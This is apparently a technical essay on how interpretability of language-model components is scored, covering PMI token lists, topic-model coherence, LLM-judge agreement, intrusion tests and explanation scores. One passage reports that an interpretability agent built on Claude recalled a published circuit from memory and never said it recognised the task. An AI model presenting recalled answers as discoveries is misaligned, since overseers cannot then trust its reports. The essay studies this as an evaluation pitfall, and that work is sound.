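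Coverage measures how much of the component's activity the list describes, which none of these corrections does. For a list L, it is the sum of p(t | e) over the tokens in L, and the evaluator can calculate it from the counts they already have. If an expert's traffic were spread over 31 equally common tokens, which corresponds to the lowest average entropy that Ternovtsii and Bilak report, a list of ten of those tokens would cover about a third of the traffic. A reader would interpret that list very differently from one that covers 0.03%.

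A list of the most frequent tokens has the highest possible coverage even if every other expert gets the same tokens, so high coverage isn't enough on its own. Printing p(e | t) and p(t | e) beside each token is more informative. An evaluator could also keep only the tokens with a PMI above some minimum, say 5 bits, and order them by frequency. In the table, this would remove "the" and put the token with 10,000 occurrences first, but the minimum is one more arbitrary setting.

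### List length is a hidden setting

Suppose that an expert receives 95% of the occurrences of the twelve month names and 70% of the occurrences of 200 chess terms. Its top 10 words by PMI are all months, so a reader would conclude that the expert is monosemantic. Its top 50 contain the twelve months and 38 chess terms, which makes the second meaning obvious.

A longer list isn't always better. If another expert receives the months and has no other preference, its top-10 list is just as clean, but its top-50 list has to include 38 tokens that have little to do with the expert. A judge could then give the expert a low coherence rating because its role is narrow. A top-10 list, however, can omit a second meaning, so ratings based on lists of different lengths aren't comparable. Ternovtsii and Bilak, for example, used the top ten tokens for one training seed and the top 50 for two others.

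Rare tokens can also fill a short list more easily than a long one. In the sample of 250,000 tokens, each expert has more than 30 one-off tokens at the PMI ceiling, so a top-10 list could consist entirely of them. A top-50 list would have room for some tokens that occur more often.

### Word lists in topic models

Topic model researchers have had the same difficulty for much longer. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, each of which is a probability distribution over words. People work out what a topic is about by reading its most probable words, much as an evaluator reads an expert's top tokens. For years, developers compared topic models by how well they predicted unseen documents, and assumed that the topics were meaningful.

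*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber et al., 2009) tested this assumption with two tasks. In one, word intrusion, a person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of a topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that people can't spot it just because it is rare. If the topic is coherent, the intruder is easy to find, like "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". The score is the fraction of people who pick the intruder, and random guessing gives one in six.

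Topic intrusion tests whether the model assigns the right topics to a document. A person sees the document's title and first few sentences along with four topics, each shown as eight words, and picks the topic that doesn't belong. Three are the topics the model weighted most heavily in that document, and the fourth, the intruder, is a random low-weight topic. The score is the log weight of the intruder minus the log weight of the topic the person picked, averaged over people. It is zero if everyone finds the intruder and becomes more negative as people reject topics that the model weighted heavily.

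Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 articles from the New York Times and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Eight paid workers did each task. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, was usually the best at predicting unseen text but did worst on the workers' tasks. Models that predicted better tended to score lower on word intrusion. One topic from the Times consisted mostly of "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", but the model had also included "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked that as the intruder.

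The correlated model may have done badly partly because of the test. Chang and colleagues point out that an intruder could come from a topic closely correlated with the one shown, which would make it harder to find even if both topics were coherent. They also removed proper nouns from both collections because early experiments required too much encyclopedic knowledge of workers.

### How PMI became the standard score for topics

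Paying people to find intruders is slow and expensive, so developers turned to automated coherence scores. The most common score sums or averages the NPMI of every pair of words in a topic's list. The probabilities used to calculate NPMI come from a reference corpus, such as Wikipedia, and two words count as occurring together if they appear in the same window of text, often ten words long.

A PMI-ranked list uses PMI between tokens and the component to choose which tokens appear, while topic coherence uses PMI between words to measure how well the words on an existing list go together. Rare words can distort both. For example, two words that occur only together have a normalized PMI (NPMI) of 1, even if they appear only a few times in the corpus.

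Developers had good evidence for coherence when they adopted it. In 2014, Lau and colleagues found that some coherence metrics, including NPMI, correlated positively with human ratings and with word intrusion, particularly when they averaged scores over all of a model's topics. This made coherence clearly better than predictive accuracy, which had correlated negatively with human judgments. But Lau and colleagues studied older topic models, and developers went on to use coherence for neural topic models, which can produce very different topics.

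*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed forty papers on neural topic models. All forty claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none had systematically asked people to judge it. Of the papers whose scores depended on a reference corpus, only 28% named the corpus, though the choice can change the score considerably. Several papers used a window as long as the whole document, a setting that nobody had compared with human judgments.

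They then trained latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard older model, and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and on the New York Times, with 50 topics per model. They tried 164 settings for each kind of model and, following common practice, kept the one with the highest NPMI. They had at least 15 people judge each topic, either by finding an intruder or by rating its top ten words on a three-point scale. They calculated that the eight workers per task in Chang and colleagues' study were too few to detect realistic differences.

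D-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI, averaging 0.256 over each topic's top five words on Wikipedia, compared with 0.156 for LDA. The models differed much less in human evaluations. Average ratings were all between 2.5 and 2.8, and people found the intruder 70 to 80% of the time for every model. D-VAE did better than LDA on intrusion but worse on ratings.

To find out how often NPMI would mislead a developer, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics from the pool of 150 and treated them as the output of two models. Depending on the task and the corpora, 31 to 48% of the significant differences in NPMI corresponded to no meaningful difference in human scores. Even the best coherence metric they tested had a false discovery rate of about one in five. When NPMI showed no significant difference, human scores still differed in 47 to 78% of cases.

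### Was coherence wrong, or did it have the wrong raters?

Coherence is still related to human judgments. In Hoyle and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between a topic's NPMI and its average human score ranged from 0.17 to 0.48 and was statistically significant for every combination of task and corpus. By comparison, one person's ratings correlated at 0.75 with the average of everyone else's. A correlation of 0.4 can help find the worst topics in a large set, but it is weak evidence for choosing between two models that people can barely tell apart.

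Some of the disagreement came from topics that the raters didn't understand. Raters said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE, and topics with higher NPMI tended to be less familiar. One D-VAE topic from the Times consisted of abbreviations from company earnings reports, such as "6mo", "otc", "qtr" and "outst". Its NPMI was 0.56, among the highest, but its average rating was 1.6 out of 3. A financial journalist would probably have rated it much higher. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded raters who didn't know the words, D-VAE's scores rose substantially, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

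Other disagreements are harder to blame on the raters. A topic with the words "medicaid", "medicare", "hospitals", "welfare", "uninsured" and "patients" had an NPMI of only 0.13, although 96% of people found the intruder. Hoyle and colleagues suggest that such words are related but don't often occur within ten words of each other. Conversely, only 23% found the intruder in a topic that included "bedroom", "taxes", "kitchen" and "broker". These words come from property listings, which are common in the Times, so the topic described the collection accurately even though most people couldn't see what the words had in common.

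### What carries over to model components

The experience with topic models is most relevant when researchers apply one metric to different kinds of component. Researchers had found that NPMI correlated with human ratings for LDA, but this correlation was a poor guide for choosing between neural topic models, some of which had much higher NPMI than any model in the original validation. Similarly, a metric validated on the neurons of a small model may not work for SAE latents or experts. A new kind of component needs its own comparison with human judgments, especially if its scores fall outside the range already tested.

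A metric can also measure the same word co-occurrence patterns that a model learned in training. Levy and colleagues explain that a popular method of training word embeddings implicitly approximates a table of PMI values. Hoyle and colleagues therefore warn that a topic model with access to embeddings could produce topics that have high NPMI but explain little about the documents. Language models learn to predict which words occur near each other, so an expert's top tokens may have high coherence for a similar reason. High coherence would then show that the tokens reflect patterns in ordinary text, but not that the expert has one function.

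Unlike an expert, a topic is a distribution over words, so its most probable words describe it directly, though incompletely. An expert's input tokens don't show what the expert does with them. People also mostly use topic models to find categories that make sense to a reader, so a reader's judgment comes much closer to the target property than when the target is a learned computation.

Coherence scores are also a poor fit for grammatical roles. Developers of topic models usually remove function words, and Chang and colleagues told their workers to judge words by meaning, not grammar. But experts handle every token, and some specialise in possessives or verb endings. Words with the same grammatical role can often replace each other in a sentence, but they don't necessarily appear near each other. An expert that handles past-tense verbs could therefore have low coherence even though its role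 is easy to state.

Word intrusion needs no reference corpus, and researchers have since adapted intrusion tests to SAE latents. But the test starts from a word list, so it can't show whether that list covers only 0.03% of a component's activity. For example, an expert that is active almost entirely on punctuation could have a very coherent list of ten rare fungus names.

Topic intrusion comes closer to testing coverage, because it compares the lists with real documents. A version for a model's experts could show a person a passage with one token marked and four word lists, three from experts the router picked for that token and one from an expert it didn't pick. If the lists consisted of rare tokens unrelated to what the experts usually process, people would identify the unpicked expert's list only about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing.

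## What does it show when LLM judges and metrics agree?

Asking people to read word lists is slow, so many evaluators give the lists to LLM judges instead. They then treat agreement among judges, or between a judge and a metric, as a sign that the ratings are right. Ternovtsii and Bilak did this for almost every expert in two mixture-of-experts models. The models share a training recipe and a random seed, but one has the cosine-similarity router and the other has the linear router. Seven of their 2,048 experts received no tokens, which left 2,041.

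Three judges rated how coherent in meaning each expert's ten highest-PMI tokens were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Ternovtsii and Bilak gave the judges a rubric with reference points for the scale, hid the experts' identities and metric scores, shuffled the order, and ran every judge twice.

| Judge | Mean rating, cosine router | Mean rating, linear router | Difference as reported | Correlation between the judge's two rounds |
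|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.32 | 7.20 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6.86 | 6.72 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.95 | 5.76 | 0.18 | 0.93 |

All three judges gave the cosine router the higher average, but none of the differences was statistically significant. If one expert is drawn at random from each model, the cosine expert has the higher rating only 3 to 4 percentage points more often than the linear one. Claude's ratings differed significantly between the routers within some layers, but the cosine router scored higher in some of those layers and the linear router in others.

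Ternovtsii and Bilak also had the judges rate 1,600 experts from models with two other seeds, this time showing the top 50 tokens. The judges no longer agreed on a winner, with differences ranging from 0.38 points in favour of the linear router to 0.25 in favour of the cosine router. Ternovtsii and Bilak suspect that common function words diluted the longer lists, but the seeds changed along with the list length, so either change could explain the disagreement.

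### Three judges, one pair of models

All three differences favour the cosine router, and Ternovtsii and Bilak think this may point to a weak advantage, which a much larger number of experts would have to confirm. But three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four, and the judges' verdicts were less independent than coin tosses because all three judges read the same lists. If this training run happened to give the cosine model slightly tidier lists, all three would probably favour it. Rating more experts from the same two models wouldn't solve this problem. The comparison needs more training runs, since two models with the same router but different seeds can also differ.

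The choice of judge affected the ratings far more than the choice of router. Gemini's averages are about 1.4 points above Claude's, roughly ten times the difference between the routers. If the ratings were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and an evaluator counted every expert rated 7 or higher as monosemantic, 56% of the cosine experts would qualify by Gemini's ratings but only 30% by Claude's. The high correlations between rounds don't reveal this gap, because adding a constant to one set of ratings doesn't change a correlation. They also compare each judge only with itself, and two judges can each be highly consistent across rounds while ranking the experts differently.

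The judges also sorted the experts by type, each labelling 44 to 54% as syntactic (punctuation, suffixes and function words), 18 to 37% as semantic and the rest as mixed. These proportions didn't differ significantly between the routers. The results suggest that a monosemantic expert need not be about a subject. But similar totals don't show that the judges agreed on which experts were syntactic. If two judges each labelled half the experts syntactic, a quarter semantic and a quarter mixed, and did so at random, they would give the same label to 37.5% of them on average.

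Ternovtsii and Bilak acknowledge several of these limits. They had no human ratings, which they say would be a more authoritative baseline, and they note that the judges use the scale very differently. They also say that their tests assume experts are independent, although experts in one model train together, so the effective sample may be smaller than 2,041.

### Judge and metric depend on the same counts

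Ternovtsii and Bilak also used the ratings to assess the automated metrics. Vocabulary entropy had the strongest correlation with the ratings, between −0.13 and −0.35 depending on the judge, so it explained at most 12% of their variance. Internal cohesion, the average similarity between the embeddings of an expert's top 20 tokens, correlated at only −0.05 to −0.14. This correlation was also in the wrong direction, since experts with more similar tokens got slightly lower ratings. Ternovtsii and Bilak infer that a concentrated vocabulary is the more reliable indicator of specialisation.

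This inference requires the ratings to track specialisation. Without human ratings or other independent evidence, the correlation shows only that entropy and the judges have something in common. They certainly share their input, because the entropy and the PMI list both come from the same table of token counts. Neither includes information about the text around a token or what the expert outputs.

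For example, the component that is active only on "bank", in texts about both rivers and finance, would look monosemantic to both the metric and the judge. The LaTeX expert could look polysemantic to both if the tokens on its list have no obvious theme.

Ternovtsii and Bilak give a real example of how little a list of top tokens may explain. They traced a sentence about a film from 1995 through the first layer of another of their models. The word "film" went almost entirely to an expert whose top tokens included "film" and "movie". But "positive" went mainly to an expert whose top tokens were "is", "Bell" and "Mah". That expert may respond to something in the surrounding text, or it may have no clear role. Neither a judge that sees only the list nor an evaluator who knows only the entropy can tell which.

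Even if the judges were good, a correlation of this size would say little about entropy. Suppose their ratings correlate at 0.8 with the experts' true coherence, and low entropy correlates at 0.35 with the ratings. Given two correlations r₁ and r₂ among three quantities, the third must lie between

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

The correlation between low entropy and true coherence could therefore be from −0.28 to 0.84. Internal cohesion has a correlation of −0.14 with the ratings, so its correlation with true coherence could be from −0.71 to 0.48. The ranges overlap, so cohesion could in principle be the better measure. Entropy would still be the better choice if its errors were unrelated to the judges' errors, but entropy and the judges share an input, which is a reason to doubt that.

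The correlations pool experts from four layers, so if both entropy and ratings vary from layer to layer, a correlation could appear that doesn't exist within any layer. The poor result for cohesion may also be due to the embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It is a small model for comparing sentences, and many of the tokens it compared here were punctuation marks or suffixes.

The ratings didn't confirm the cosine router's advantage in vocabulary entropy, but they don't contradict it either, because entropy and ratings are too weakly correlated for a difference in one to predict a difference in the other. Suppose the entropy gap equals half the standard deviation among experts. With a correlation of −0.13, the cosine expert in a random pair should have the higher rating about 4 percentage points more often than the other expert, which is about what Ternovtsii and Bilak found. With a correlation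 of −0.35, it would be about 10 points. The ratings are therefore compatible with a small advantage in purity or none, and the claim that the cosine experts are 10% more specialised is only about token counts.

### Severity, position and familiarity

A judge's biases affect its ratings whatever evidence it gets. The gap between Gemini and Claude is an example of severity, the tendency to rate everything lower than other raters do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with decision models, another kind of automated judge, on tasks where people had also given ratings. Both kinds tended to give lower ratings than people did. Severity does no harm if an evaluator only wants to rank components, but it distorts any claim about how many are interpretable.

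The same study found that the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The LLM judges also made nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high reasoning effort. The paper lists several possible causes that its data can't separate, including overly literal reading, shared training data and a reluctance to give top marks. Another possible cause is disagreement among the human raters, in which case some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible.

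Position bias is a tendency to favour whatever comes first, or last, in a prompt. The usual precaution is to randomise the order, as Ternovtsii and Bilak did with their experts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, likewise randomised which of two answers their judges saw first. Randomising stops the bias from consistently helping one side, but the bias still adds noise to each verdict.

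Judges can also be too lenient towards answers like their own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used strong models to mark the answers of others and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider. This happens because a judge that makes the same mistake as the other model marks the wrong answer as correct. Similarly, when one language model writes a description of a latent and a related model rates it, a wrong description could get a high rating because both models associate the example texts with the same wrong concept.

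Finally, a judge may prefer familiar subjects, as the human raters in Hoyle and colleagues' topic-model study seemed to. An LLM judge could rate a list of storm words above a list of symbols from an obscure notation, even if the two experts were equally specialised. Hiding the experts' identities wouldn't prevent this, because the judge has to read the tokens, and they reveal the subject.

### Agreement that is no better than chance

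Raw agreement between judges can be high even when their ratings are random. If two judges each call 90% of latents interpretable and choose them at random, they will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both are 82% in this example, so kappa is zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that raw and chance-corrected agreement diverged when judges rated the safety and helpfulness of answers in several languages. The judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with each other.

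Measures for rankings also have a chance level. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared CLVQ-VAE, a method that assigns each token's activations to one of 400 concepts, with a single-layer version, an SAE and a clustering method. For each text, four LLM judges saw the model's prediction and the concept each method had assigned to the most influential word. They rated how well the concept would support the prediction, from 1 to 3.

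CLVQ-VAE had the highest average rating, 1.89, compared with 1.82, 1.80 and 1.68 for the other methods, but the standard deviations were almost 0.9. It also won 66.7% of the pairwise comparisons between methods, while the others won 44.4% each. The method with the higher average wins a comparison, however small its lead.

Garg and colleagues measured agreement among the judges with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all judges rank the methods identically. But n judges who rank at random will have an average W of 1/n, which is 0.25 for four judges. The average rank correlation between pairs of judges is easier to interpret and equals (nW − 1)/(n − 1).

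| Texts | Kendall's W | Average rank correlation between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.900 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| News stories by topic | 0.225 | −0.03 |
| Average | 0.533 | 0.38 |

For news stories, the agreement between the judges' rankings of the methods was indistinguishable from chance. Garg and colleagues call the overall agreement moderate, but that figure averages the news result with a very good one. Two of the four judges were closely related Gemini models, so some agreement is unsurprising. The prompt template also puts the name of a configuration above each concept, which could have influenced the ratings if those names identified the methods.

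Judges can agree strongly without measuring what the evaluator cares about. When Garg and colleagues compared three ways of initialising their method, average agreement was much higher, with a W of 0.793. The judges slightly preferred spherical k-means to ordinary k-means, and both to random initialisation. They may have agreed mostly that random initialisation was the worst. But Garg and colleagues also removed each concept from the model's representation of a text and measured how much worse a classifier then did. Removing the concepts found with ordinary k-means had the largest effect in 7 of 12 cases. They conclude that the better choice depends on whether one wants concepts that affect predictions or concepts that make sense to people.

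Garg and colleagues also ran a small human study, which supports their main result more directly. Fourteen people saw word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews and guessed whether the model had classified each sentence as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's prediction 78% of the time with word clouds from CLVQ-VAE and 54% with word clouds from clustering. Unlike the judges, the participants didn't know the prediction in advance, so their guesses could be wrong. The study covers only two of the four methods and one of the three datasets.

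### Three judges can be worth 1.4

Judges who agree far more often than chance may still be making the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues measured this on pairs of answers for which they already knew the better one. For each judge, they recorded which pairs it got wrong, then calculated the average correlation ρ̄ between the errors of two judges. A panel of n judges has an effective size of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄),

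which is the number of judges with independent errors whose average would be equally precise. Ten judges based on small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21 and an effective size of 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three of them worth about 1.4 independent judges. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

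Choosing judges from different companies, as Ternovtsii and Bilak did, may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' data, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers and at 0.40 between Gemini models. These correlations changed little after adjusting for how difficult each pair was to judge. Adding five weaker judges to the six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of its majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was 93.3% accurate. Effective size describes how precise an average is, but judges can be independent and still be inaccurate.

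Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even more overlap on a different task. Nine LLMs from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels for each item. The nine judges had an effective size of 2.2. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, hardly higher than its best member's 71.8%.

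Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose half of a model's experts are coherent, and a judge rates 80% of the coherent ones and 20% of the others favourably. After one favourable verdict, an expert has an 80% chance of being coherent. A second favourable verdict from a judge with independent errors raises that to 94%. If the two judges' errors correlate at 0.56, it rises only to 85%, and if the second judge always repeats the first, it stays at 80%.

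Kohli and Hossain and colleagues could measure shared errors because they had reference answers. An evaluator of word lists usually has none, and the lists add another source of shared error. If the lists are misleading for one expert in five, even a thousand judges with unrelated training would tend to be wrong about the same experts. Agreement is therefore strong evidence only if the judges or metrics use different information about the component and would go wrong on different components.

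### Finding the intruder

Ratings are hard to check because there is no right answer to compare them with. Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoid this problem in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* by adapting word intrusion to SAE latents. A judge sees five 32-token snippets of text. Four activate the latent at roughly the same strength and have the active tokens highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate the latent and has random tokens highlighted. The score is how often the judge finds the intruder, and random guessing gives 20%.

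This test has advantages over rating a list or a description. The judge sees the tokens in context, and a poor explanation can't lower the score because nobody has to write one. The latent's activations also determine the right answer, so an evaluator can check the judge's answers without a second judge.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the snippets came from the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. In a comparison of 40 latents, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's.

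The scores of the four larger LLMs correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with each other, but only at 0.77 to 0.84 with the human scores. The simpler explanation for this gap is noise in the human scores, though the LLMs could again be sharing errors. The LLMs did 100 trials per latent and the humans 10 to 20. If the true accuracy is 65%, the standard error is 12 percentage points with 15 trials and 5 with 100. People also tended to score higher than the LLMs, so an LLM's score may underestimate how interpretable a latent is to a person. Paulo and Belrose see the higher human scores as good news, because they suggest that the LLMs weren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

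They then changed the test so that all five snippets activated the latent, but the intruder did so at a different strength. If a latent were simply on or off and had one meaning, the judge would do no better than guessing, which is right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak intruder among very strong examples 51% of the time, so most latents can't be that simple. But it found a very strong intruder among weak examples only about 13% of the time. Perhaps the strong example showed the latent's theme most clearly, so it looked like it belonged. If so, the judge was making a systematic mistake, which asking it again would not have revealed.

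Their second test takes much less compute because it replaces the LLM with an embedding model. It checks whether the embedding of a new snippet that activates the latent is closer, on average, to those of other activating snippets than to those of non-activating ones, then does the reverse for a non-activating snippet. These scores correlated at only 0.48 with human intruder scores. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the embedding reflects the whole snippet and is not very sensitive to the highlighted tokens. Ternovtsii and Bilak used the same embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to measure internal cohesion, so there is some reason to think the model caused cohesion's poor results with the judges.

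Agreement between LLM judges and people is better evidence here than agreement among judges is for word lists. However, the human raters were the two people who designed the test, and they rated only 56 latents in one small model. Their results support using an LLM in place of a person to decide whether a latent's examples belong together. The test isn't designed to measure what the latent does to the model's output.

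### Matching a published explanation

Another way to get a right answer is to use components that researchers have already explained. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that investigates circuits, groups of components that together perform a task. Most of these components are attention heads, which move information from one token to another. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, designs experiments on each component, describes its role and groups components with similar roles. A judge, GPT-5, then matches each description to one of the roles that human experts have published for that circuit.

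The agent did fairly well on six published tasks, though it rarely matched the experts perfectly. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanations in one go, did about as well. Haklay and colleagues then examined what a match shows. The experts had identified only two to seven roles per task, so a judge that chose among the roles at random, with equal probability, would be right between 14 and 50% of the time.

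The agent may also have known the answers. One of the tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for this task, it listed the individual heads and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Both models had probably seen the published paper in training, so the agreement between the agent, the judge and the paper could all come from the paper.

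Claude's recall of published results was easy to overlook because, during its experiments, it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology in its explanations, and still made mistakes. On other tasks, it didn't recall the published result but could guess something close to it. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, it proposed an algorithm similar to the published one without any experimental evidence.

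To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly fell until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. The sharp fall suggests that the agent used the evidence, since its accuracy would not have dropped if it had relied on memory alone. The stability before that point is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been relying on memory or picking out the real pattern despite the noise.

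The published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head differently would lose points even if its description was better.

As an alternative, they propose a test that needs neither published explanations nor a judge. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to and, separately, the weights that determine what it passes on. They use the average change in the predicted probabilities as the distance between the two heads. A silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, then shows whether heads are closer to others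 in their own group than to those in the nearest other group.

Across five tasks, random groups had silhouette scores between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. In four of the tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to be closer to the experts' groupings, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74. In the fifth there was practically no correlation. This agreement is more informative than a match that GPT-5 judged correct, because the distances used in the silhouette scores come from changing the model's weights and don't depend on what any language model has memorized.

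Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that doesn't solve every problem they found. An agent that remembers the right groups from a published paper will get a good score without discovering anything. The score also doesn't depend on the descriptions, so an agent that groups the right heads together could describe their job incorrectly without lowering its score.

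## What can a high explanation score hide?

An explanation score measures how well an LLM judge can use a description to predict when a component is active. Anyone can check these predictions by running the model, which isn't possible for a rating of a word list. But a description can score highly even if it is far too broad, leaves out some of the component's meanings, or fits a hundred other components equally well. Even a description that predicts activity perfectly may reveal little about how the component affects the model's output.

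### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring for neurons in GPT-2. The judge, GPT-4, reads a description and a text and predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each token. If aₜ is the true activation on token t and sₜ is the predicted one, the score is their Pearson correlation:

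ρ = Σ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ (aₜ − ā)² Σ (sₜ − s̄)²].

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in proportion to the true activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Evaluators usually use both the texts with the strongest activations and some random texts, because a small random sample would contain few activations. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the vast majority of its descriptions scored poorly.

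Simulation is expensive because the judge has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each with Llama 70b would cost about $3,600. They propose two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing, which would cost about $590 and $680.

In detection, the judge reads the description and five texts at a time, and decides for each text whether the latent is active anywhere in it. With equal numbers of active and inactive texts, the score is

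accuracy = ½ (share of active texts accepted + share of inactive texts rejected),

so guessing gets 50%. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 inactive texts and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the latent's activation range.

Fuzzing applies the same idea to individual tokens. Some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the description. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a version in which half the items are active texts with the right tokens marked, a quarter are active texts with the wrong tokens marked, and a quarter are inactive texts with random tokens marked. The score is again the share of correct answers. The position of the marks can also reveal the answer, a problem that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) investigates.

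A description can do well on one test and badly on another. Over 800 descriptions, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One of their descriptions, of verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised the marked verbs, but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Another, of web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In simulation, the judge also had to work out which part of the address activated the latent.

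Detection and fuzzing also don't measure how strongly a latent is active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested this on 80 synthetic latents, each with a correct description and one that swapped the strong and medium activations. Both descriptions identify the same texts as active, so a yes-or-no test can barely distinguish them. The paper's own scoring method gave the correct description the higher score more often than binary detection did, by 42 percentage points after allowing for ties, and more often than an adapted version of fuzzing did, by 76 points.

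### Purity

Purity has no single definition in this literature. The ratings from Ternovtsii and Bilak's judges have no formula beyond an average. In research on clustering, purity is the share of a cluster's members that belong to its most common category. An evaluator could apply this to a component by having a judge assign each of n active examples to a category and calculating

purity = max n_c / n,

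where n_c is the number of examples in category c.

The purity calculation uses only active examples. A latent that is active only on a few uses of the word "stop" would have 100% purity if the judge had a category for that word. Purity would also be 100% if the judge put every example in the category "English text". A purity score therefore means little unless the evaluator fixes the categories in advance and reports how broad they are.

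### Twenty out of twenty with 2% precision

A description needs both recall and precision. Recall is the share of the texts that activate the component that the description covers, and precision is the share of the texts the description covers that activate the component. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) argues that simulation scoring depends too much on recall. It cites a component from Bills and colleagues' work that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a description that covered every "stop" still got a high score.

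Suppose a latent is active on only one in 50 natural uses of "stop". An evaluator tests the description "the word stop" on ten texts that activate the latent and ten random texts that don't. All the active texts contain the word and none of the random ones do, so the judge gets 20 out of 20. The test didn't include any of the uses of "stop" that leave the latent inactive, so the score doesn't show that the description is too broad.

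Adding more random texts barely helps. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, a random text of 32 tokens contains an inactive "stop" about 0.3% of the time. The chance of getting at least one such text is 3% with ten random texts and 27% with a hundred. Even if one turns up, the judge makes only one mistake in 200 texts and scores 99.5%.

| Test of "the word stop" | With random inactive texts | With a more demanding sample |
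|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1.00 | 0.14 over all natural text |
| Detection | 100% | 50% if every inactive text contains "stop" |
| Fuzzing | 100% | 50% if "stop" is also marked in those texts |
| Purity | 100% | 100%, because inactive texts don't count |

The simulation scores are based on the assumption that the latent is equally strong whenever it is active. The correlation over all natural text is then approximately the square root of the precision, so a precision of 0.02 gives a correlation of about 0.14.

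The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because latents become more specific. If a latent were active on only one in 500 uses of "stop", a description covering every use of the word would get the same 20 out of 20, with a precision of 0.2%. A description that is too narrow is easier to detect. If it mentions only "don't stop", the judge will reject active texts containing "can't stop", and the score will fall.

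In the *Kronecker Factorization* paper, one latent was active on parts of the phrase "said in a statement". Its automated description was about structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases and "formal contextual markers". That description covers a great deal of ordinary prose, yet it scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing.

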